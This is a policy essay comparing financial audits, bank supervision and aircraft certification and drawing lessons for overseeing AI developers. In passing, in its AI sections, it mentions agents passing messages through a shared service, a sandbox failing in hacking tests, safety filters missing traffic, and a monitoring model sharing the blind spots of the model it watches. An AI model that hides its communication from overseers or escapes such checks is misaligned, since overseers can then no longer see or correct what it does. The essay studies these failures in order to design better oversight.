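A deficient audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The PCAOB also picks most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better than these numbers suggest. Even so, in 2023, two decades after Enron, inspectors found too little evidence behind more than a third of the EY audits they checked.

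The sudden improvement in 2025 may not be entirely real. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, reports that the combined rate for the four biggest firms fell from 20 to 8 percent in one year, when the earlier trend would have predicted 14 to 17 percent. He puts the odds of such a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000. The PCAOB had published a study to explain a smaller improvement the year before, but it published none this time.

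Kramer suspects that the PCAOB, or possibly the SEC, removed findings after the firms complained. Each firm sees a draft of its report and has 30 days to contest it. In 2025 the board dated all four firms' reports the same day, but in 2026 the dates ranged from 21 May to 22 July. The last report was for EY, which had improved the most. The PCAOB's new chairman and the SEC's chief accountant are both former EY auditors.

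EY attributes the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer acknowledges that his explanation is speculative. Some of the improvement must be real, since the rates were already falling before the board changed, but outsiders can't determine how much because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections secret.

### The PCAOB in 2026

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members and approved a 2026 budget of $362 million, a cut of 9.4 percent. It also cut the chairman's pay by 52 percent, CFO Dive reports.

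Logothetis, who took over in February, compares the PCAOB to the aviation regulator and says its main job is to prevent "crashes", meaning major audit failures (CFO Brew). He wants inspections to concentrate on each company's biggest risks. The board is also shifting its attention from individual audits to audit firms' quality control systems. A new standard for those systems takes effect on 15 December 2026, after the SEC gave final approval in November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). In June the board had proposed no longer requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

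There is a case for both changes. A firm with good quality controls should do all its audits well, including those nobody inspects. But a firm can have excellent manuals and still do poor audits, which inspectors discover by reviewing individual audit files.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed that a trustee held €1.9 billion for it in escrow accounts at banks in Asia. EY had audited Wirecard for more than a decade.

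Between 2016 and 2018, EY did not ask Singapore's OCBC Bank directly about the money but relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in City AM's *EY ‘failed to request Wirecard bank statements for three years’*. Wirecard later said that the accounts had moved to two banks in the Philippines.

After press reports of fraud, Wirecard hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG found that original documents were missing and never received bank statements to prove that about €1 billion had arrived in escrow, the NZ Herald reported. Wirecard's former head of accounting later admitted forging documents KPMG had requested, according to The Irish Times (2022).

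In June 2020 the two Philippine banks told EY that they could not match the account numbers to any account (Philstar (2020)). Both banks then announced that Wirecard had never been a client. Within days the company admitted that the money probably didn't exist, and it filed for insolvency.

EY had plenty of evidence before June 2020, but nearly all of it came from Wirecard or from someone Wirecard had chosen. One reply from the right department of a real bank was stronger evidence than years of this paperwork. An auditor has to find the bank's address independently, because a company that forges statements can also supply a false contact to confirm them. The PCAOB tightened its rules in 2023, and auditors must now confirm cash with whoever holds it or get reliable evidence directly from an outside source (Federal Register, 2023).

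Germany also had regulators for company accounts and for auditors. *What are the wider supervisory implications of the Wirecard case?*, a study by Langenbucher and Leuz for the European Parliament, concluded that every line of defence, from Wirecard's internal controls to the market supervisor, had contributed to the scandal.

### What carries over from company audits to AI

Section 404 is probably the most useful model for AI audits. When Anthropic's weapons filters missed its contractors' conversations, an auditor who looked only for harm would have had little to report. Under a test like section 404's, the gap would still count as a material weakness, because a dangerous request could easily have gone through undetected. The auditor also wouldn't have to estimate the probability of an epidemic.

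AI auditors should be inspected too, as financial auditors are. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The Under Secretary could revoke an IVO's licence under the FRONTIER Act but would have no duty to inspect its files regularly. An AI inspection body should also publish its results, as the PCAOB does. Kramer could question the 2025 figures only because the PCAOB publishes a comparable number for each firm every year.

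Financial auditors have several advantages that AI auditors mostly lack:

| In company accounts | At an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Detailed rules for what each figure means | Frameworks that each company writes for itself |
| A ledger that must balance | Computing use, which should match the logged activity |
| Banks, customers and suppliers who can confirm entries | Cloud providers, and sometimes the victims of an incident |
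| Mostly past transactions | Past controls, but also the chance of a future catastrophe |
| Thousands of known errors and frauds to learn from | Many small incidents and no catastrophe |

The ledger helps auditors catch fraud because accountants record every transaction twice. A company that invents a sale must also invent the money or the debt that the sale produced. Wirecard's fake profits had to appear in its accounts as fake assets, and eventually someone asked to see those assets. An AI company that hides a dangerous test result doesn't have to falsify anything else. Computing records are the closest equivalent to a ledger, since every chip that ran must have been doing something, but they show only that a model ran, not whether it behaved well.

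Confirmation works for some AI claims. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, so an auditor checking its 14-day wait could write to Amazon and ask how many chips Anthropic used in that period. But Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors, which makes it a less independent source than an ordinary bank. Google owns its data centres and designs its own chips, so nobody outside the company could confirm its figures. An auditor would also have to write to cloud providers that a developer doesn't list as suppliers, because a developer hiding a training run would leave the provider it used off the list.

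No outsider can confirm to an auditor that a model is safe. Reasonable assurance therefore makes sense for a claim such as "the filters screened all traffic in 2026". To give the same assurance for "the risk of catastrophe is acceptable", the auditor would have to use the audit risk formula with numbers that nobody knows how to estimate well.

### Examiners inside banks

A bank can have accurate accounts and still take reckless risks with its depositors' money, so governments supervise how banks are run. In the United States, the Federal Reserve (the central bank), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share this job.

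The OCC keeps resident examiners at the largest national banks all year, and the Federal Reserve gives each of the biggest banking groups a dedicated team. Federal law allows OCC examiners to make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and to question its staff under oath. Examiners read board papers, internal audits and risk reports, and they sample individual loans. A bank can show its supervisors confidential legal advice and still have the right to withhold it from people who sue the bank.

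Examiners rate banks on what they find. The best-known scale, CAMELS, runs from 1 (strong) to 5 (close to failure). It covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market changes such as rising interest rates. Supervisors keep the ratings secret and bar banks from revealing their own, partly because news of a poor rating could lead depositors to rush to withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail.

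When examiners want a bank to fix something, they can choose from a series of steps:

| Step | Can a court enforce it? | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| "Matter requiring attention" | No | No |
| "Matter requiring immediate attention" | No | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | No | No |
| Written agreement or cease-and-desist order | Yes | Usually |

A formal order can be very demanding. In 2018, after Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of accounts that customers never asked for, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its end-of-2017 size until it improved its governance. The limit lasted more than seven years.

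*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) tested whether closer supervision makes banks safer. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors, even when banks of the same size in other districts don't. The paper compared these two groups and found that the banks with more attention made less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

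Resident examiners can also become too close to the banks they supervise. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. Beim's report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up at the New York Fed. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed placed at Goldman Sachs in 2011, secretly recorded meetings in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. It denied that her findings were the reason, and a court threw out her lawsuit.

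### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology start-ups, grew its assets from $71 billion to $211 billion between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion from selling some of these bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for about $100 billion more the following morning, when regulators closed the bank.

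The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision seven weeks later, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr. It shows that examiners had found serious problems long before the run:

| Date | What the supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Sent six findings on how the bank would raise cash in an emergency |
| May 2022 | Sent three findings on its board, its risk management and its internal audit |
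| August 2022 | Rated its governance deficient and started drafting a memorandum of understanding |
| November 2022 | Sent a finding on how it modelled interest rate risk |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank failed, with the memorandum still a draft |

By then the bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The examiners had all the access they needed, and the first of these warnings came 16 months before the failure. But each step took months, and none forced the bank to act.

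The review blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors were slow to see how serious the weaknesses were and did not make sure the bank fixed them. Supervisory staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The bank's managers had changed the assumptions in its interest rate model so that the risk looked smaller. An AI developer could change the figures behind its risk estimates in much the same way.

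Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision in 2025, thinks instead that supervisors spent too much time on governance and paperwork and not enough on the bank's core financial risks. The record partly supports both views. The two or three findings that matter can get lost in a list of 31, and the supervisors did underrate the interest rate risk. But they had identified the weakness in emergency cash in 2021, and better focus alone would not have fixed it, because someone still had to make the bank act.

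### Changes to bank supervision since 2025

Bowman's view now guides policy. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve published principles under which examiners should concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on procedures and documents. A month earlier, the OCC and the FDIC had proposed a rule that would largely restrict "matters requiring attention" to problems that could materially harm a bank's finances and to violations of the law. The Federal Reserve Board also planned to cut its supervision and regulation staff by about 30 percent by the end of 2026.

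Under a rating rule that took effect in early 2026, a large banking group can keep its "well managed" status with a deficient rating in one of three areas (capital, liquidity, or governance and controls), as long as that rating isn't the worst grade. Previously, a deficient rating in any of the three cost the group that status and, with it, some freedom to expand. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company was deficient only in governance in August 2022, so under the new rule it would have kept the status until it failed.

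Supporters expect examiners with shorter lists to press harder on the remaining items. They could, but governance problems often appear before financial losses. Under a similar rule for AI, evaluators would have to ignore weak procedures until they could point to a material danger. At OpenAI in May 2026, for example, the visible problem was mostly that warning signs did not reach the right leaders.

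### What carries over from bank supervision to AI

AI laws could copy the protection for legal advice almost word for word. Companies would have less reason to withhold documents from an embedded evaluator if sharing them didn't also make them available to people suing the company. Supervisors also compare how several banks handle the same risk, and evaluators could do this with even four or five AI developers. If four developers review every serious alert from their agents within an hour and the fifth takes three days, the evaluator can ask why without first deciding how much risk is acceptable.

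The growth limit on Wells Fargo suggests a sanction stronger than a letter but weaker than a shutdown. A state could let a developer keep selling its current models but forbid it to use a new model internally until the company had repaired its monitoring. Officials would probably be more willing to use such an order than one that cut off millions of customers.

The Silicon Valley Bank case suggests that the law should also set deadlines for escalation. For example, it could impose such a limit automatically if a developer had not fixed a serious finding after 60 days, unless a named official signed a public waiver. The bank's supervisors had to justify every escalation but not delay. AB 1, as its sponsor's office describes it, has the same weakness because its emergency orders are triggered by critical safety incidents and not by overdue repairs.

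Bank ratings are kept secret mainly because a poor one could cause a run by depositors. AI companies have no depositors, so there is less reason to keep their ratings secret. Details that would help an attacker should stay secret, but a grade for "monitoring of internal agents" would reveal little.

Bank supervisors also have measurements that AI evaluators don't. They can calculate how much a bank would lose if interest rates rose by two percentage points, and they can require enough shareholders' money to absorb the loss. Nobody can calculate the equivalent loss for a model that might help someone build a weapon, and no reserve would make up for mass deaths. The government can also protect depositors after a bank fails, but it could not recover a dangerous model after thieves copied it. When regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday, the government protected every deposit, and customers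 had access to all their money on Monday.

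## How aviation certifies aircraft and inspects manufacturers

Aviation regulators judge how a company manages its risks, as bank supervisors do, but they also judge the product. An American airline can't carry passengers on a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its design. The FAA then oversees the factory, each finished aircraft and the fleet in service.

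The system has a very good safety record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign officials, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) a five-year average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. The panel met because two of those crashes had exposed serious faults in the system.

### From the design to the fleet

| Stage | What the manufacturer supplies | What the FAA does |
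|---|---|---|
| Design | Drawings, calculations, test reports and a statement that it has complied | Issues a type certificate |
| Factory | A written quality system, including checks on suppliers | Audits the factory and issues a production certificate |
| Each aircraft | Inspections and a flight test | Issues an airworthiness certificate, directly or through a designee |
| Service | Reports of failures and defects | Orders repairs or grounds the fleet |

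*Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, published in the government's online rulebook, the eCFR, puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. The FAA can make any inspection or flight test it needs to check the manufacturer's case. It must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe, so the design stage combines a compliance audit with an adequacy assessment. If a design is too new for the existing rules to cover, the FAA writes special conditions for that aircraft.

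After a manufacturer shows that an aircraft meets the requirements, nobody may change the aircraft before the FAA's own test unless the FAA allows it. A similar rule for AI would prevent a company from giving the government one version of a model to test and then releasing another.

The FAA's *Production Certificates* describes the factory audit, which covers the organisation, buildings, quality system and design data. A manufacturer that passes can obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft "without further showing", although the FAA may still inspect any aircraft. The manufacturer must name an accountable manager with authority over production, and FAA inspectors may visit its suppliers.

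After an aircraft enters service, its manufacturer has 24 hours to report any of 13 kinds of failure, such as a fire caused by faulty equipment. It must also report a defect that could cause one of these failures, even if no failure has occurred, but California's SB 53 doesn't require reports of most AI incidents that injure nobody. The manufacturer's 24 hours start only when it determines that there is something to report, so slow detection can delay reports in aviation too. The FAA can respond with an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in aircraft already in service.

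### One failure in a billion flight hours

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) tells manufacturers how to analyse failures. The worse the effect of a failure, the less likely it has to be:

| Failure | Worst typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort and slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
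| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last limit applies separately to each failure condition that could destroy the aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the arithmetic. The goal is less than one accident from system failures in 10 million hours, and a large aircraft might have 100 potentially fatal failure conditions:

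10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹

If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours. A failure condition right at the limit would have about a 6 percent chance of ever occurring.

For ordinary equipment, engineers can calculate such small probabilities from the failure rates of parts. If each of two independent pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. Manufacturers know the rate for each pump because airlines have used similar pumps for decades.

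### Why testing cannot demonstrate it for software

Software fails in situations its programmers handled wrongly, not because it wears out, and there is no table of failure rates for mistakes that haven't been found. In the 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli asked whether testing could provide a failure rate instead.

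They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Testers would have to wait about 10 billion hours, on average, to see it fail once:

| Copies tested at once | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Failure-free tests do little to show that a failure rate is below one in a billion per hour. By the 3/n rule, that would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure.

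Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether testers could instead fix each bug they find and project the improvement forward. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent after six rounds of fixes. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

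Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Proving that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as proving that a single program fails rarely enough.

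Systems that rarely receive input are an exception. If a program receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can reach the target in 16 days. The exception does not cover flight-control computers, which handle ten or more inputs every second.

AI developers can run far more copies than Butler and Finelli thought feasible. A million copies would accumulate 10 billion hours in about 14 months. But those hours would count only if the test conditions matched real use, and testers cannot include jailbreaks that have yet to be invented. The developer would also probably have replaced the model before the test ended.

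### What aviation relies on instead

The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible. Manufacturers use "development assurance", a documented series of steps meant to prevent mistakes or catch them early. Engineers write down everything the system must do, check that the list is complete and correct, and verify that the design meets it. They do more of this work where a failure would do more harm. Under DO-178C, the industry's software standard, a program whose failure could be catastrophic must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for one whose failure would be minor.

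These steps provide evidence that the engineers were careful, but they don't estimate how often the software will fail. The belief that careful work leads to extremely reliable software rests on experience and judgement. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments could not establish which development method is best at this level of reliability.

Redundancy protects against some of the mistakes that remain. The FAA requires designers to assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely, and to make sure that the failure won't be catastrophic. Two sensors with separate wiring and power supplies are better than one excellent sensor. Since the A320, Airbus has used flight-control computers with different hardware and software, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk that they share a mistake.

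Manufacturers must also analyse what happens after each failure, including whether pilots would notice the problem and could respond in time. But the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable, the analysis may treat the correct response as certain.

### Company employees who work for the regulator

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of every design, so it delegates much of the work. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), selected employees of a manufacturer decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design comply with the rules. The manufacturer still pays them. Around the time of the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

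Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider extensive delegation unsafe in itself. The people who know a system best often work for the company that designed it. But delegation is safe only if the regulator understands enough to decide which work to keep for itself.

### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in June 2012 as a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS took its readings from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

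The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading made the flight-control software, MCAS, push the nose down repeatedly.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but much of what would have shown the danger never reached the right people:

| What Boeing or its staff knew | What reached the FAA |
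|---|---|
| In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful | Flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers did not |
| An internal analysis rated a sensor failure as potentially catastrophic, though extremely unlikely | Nothing, because the rules did not require Boeing to submit it |
| A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and found the result catastrophic | Nothing; federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds |
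| A Boeing employee with delegated FAA authority worried about faulty sensor data and repeated activation | Nothing; the employee raised it only inside Boeing |
| A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft | Nothing until after the first crash |

The first two rows come from a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) and The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. The other rows draw mainly on the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote.

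According to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, so the FAA did not make it an area of emphasis. Boeing also did not classify it as safety-critical. An auditor who uses a company's own risk ratings to decide what to inspect can be misled in the same way.

The investigators disagreed about the cause. The House Transportation Committee accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment" and the FAA of being captured by the company it regulated, citing cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts to side with Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put more weight on staff shortages, out-of-date documents and cumbersome procedures, though it also heard of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff. It warned that complying with every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety".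 The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS even though it and Boeing had followed the established process.

Monitoring of the aircraft in service also failed. After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying. That December, the agency estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The second crash happened three months later.

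The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months while Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors. Even during the grounding, Senate Commerce Committee staff found, Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted. The FAA called the allegations unsubstantiated.

### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the terms:

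- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command.
- The FAA approves each employee who acts for it at a large manufacturer and gives them FAA advisers to talk to. Managers may not interfere with their work.
- The FAA may not delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.
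- Manufacturers need a formal system for finding and managing safety risks, and their employees have stronger protection when they report problems.

Congress also told the FAA to make manufacturers document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly. The FAA issued guidance on this in August 2024, more than three and a half years later.

An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegated staff, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish them through salaries and layoff rankings. Even when a law forbids interference, it is much harder to prevent if the company still decides an employee's pay.

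### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the cabin wall of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening for an optional exit. Nobody died. The design was sound, but the four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing.

Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair some rivets. Nobody created the required record of its removal, so no inspector knew to check that the bolts were back. An auditor who sampled Boeing's removal records could have found every record in order and would not have seen that this one was missing.

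The FAA then audited Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage, for six weeks. The New York Times reported the results in March 2024 from an FAA presentation:

| Company | Product audits | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | 89 | 33 |
| Spirit AeroSystems | 13 | 7 |

Each product audit examined one part of the production process, so these figures don't mean that a third of Boeing's aircraft were unsafe. Inspectors who watched the work at Spirit saw mechanics use a hotel key card to check a door seal and dish soap to lubricate one. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told Congress that its earlier approach had been "too focused on paperwork audits and not focused enough on inspections". The agency planned to increase its inspectors at the two companies from 24 to 55.

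In January 2024 the FAA also capped production of the MAX at 38 aircraft a month. Like the limit on Wells Fargo's growth, the cap let Boeing keep operating but not expand production until it fixed its problems.

Restrictions loosened in 2025, although the FAA was still finding problems:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years |
| June 2025 | Accident investigators blamed Boeing's training and oversight for the missing bolts, and faulted the FAA's audits |
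| September 2025 | The FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had allegedly pressed a delegated colleague to approve an aircraft that did not meet standards |
| Later that month | The FAA let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some aircraft again, in alternate weeks |
| October 2025 | The FAA raised the cap to 42 aircraft a month |

Boeing planned a further increase, to 47 a month, for 2026. Alternating weeks is a sensible way to return authority because the FAA can compare the aircraft Boeing approves with those its own inspectors approve. As of June 2026, the rules still let a manufacturer with a production certificate obtain airworthiness certificates without further evidence, so the tighter checks on Boeing depend on the FAA continuing to use its discretion.

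### Learning from accidents and near misses

Some of aviation's best sources of evidence don't depend on audits. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the near miss.

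The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects such near misses. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names and publishes warnings. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can generally avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. Because people choose what to report, the reports can show that a problem exists but not how often it occurs.

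The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has been fully independent of the Transportation Department since 1975, investigates accidents. It can subpoena evidence and publish its conclusions, but it can't fine anyone or write rules. The FAA must respond to the board's recommendations within 90 days. Lawyers can't use the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have somewhat less reason to fight over the wording.

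Because the NTSB doesn't certify aircraft or inspect factories, it can criticise the FAA without criticising its own work. In the door-plug case, it listed the FAA's ineffective audits as a contributing cause. But its independence couldn't make up for missing evidence. Boeing could find no record of who had opened the plug and had recorded over the security video, so the board had to reconstruct events from interviews, photographs and messages.

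### What AI regulators could copy

An independent investigator would be one of the easiest features of aviation oversight to copy, because it needs no agreed standard for what makes a model safe. A public board with subpoena power could have investigated the Hugging Face incident without the limits that METR and Redwood Research accepted, and could have examined whether California's reporting rules had worked.

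Confidential reporting could start almost as quickly. An engineer at one AI company who saw agents pass messages through a shared service could warn the other companies without naming their employer. A body that doesn't enforce AI law should run the system, for the same reason that NASA handles pilots' reports. The promise of leniency would need limits, so that a company couldn't escape punishment for a serious violation by having an employee report it.

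Regulators could also require companies to report defects before they cause harm and to submit internal analyses that contradict their official risk ratings. The Boeing 737 MAX is a strong argument for requiring those analyses. If a company's own staff do safety checks on the government's behalf, they should be able to contact officials directly and have some protection for their pay.

Auditors could apply aviation's rule against single failures to AI companies without knowing any failure rates. OpenAI's sandbox in the July hacking tests and the setting behind Anthropic's contractor gap were both single points of failure, and an auditor could look for others today. But two safeguards satisfy the rule only if they would fail for different reasons, and a model that monitors another copy of itself may well have the same blind spots.

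The one-in-a-billion target is much less useful for AI. Aviation derived it from a record of real accidents, and engineers use the known failure rates of parts to show that a design meets it. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and attackers choose the inputs most likely to defeat a safeguard. If an official required the same number for AI, developers would mostly submit invented calculations.

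Development assurance transfers only partly to AI. A company can document its requirements, tests and changes, and an auditor can check that the code around a model, such as the code that routes requests through a filter, does what the company specified. But engineers can't trace each of a model's billions of weights to a written requirement, because the weights are learned in training rather than written by programmers.

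A type certificate also suits a product that changes slowly. Certifying the MAX took almost five years, and each aircraft can fly for decades. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra in about four months. A regulator could approve an AI company's methods for testing and controlling its models, much as the FAA approves a factory, and also check each new model before its release. The FAA can rely on its approval of a factory because an inspector can compare each aircraft with an approved design. The separate check on AI models would be useful because a new model may have abilities that no earlier model had.
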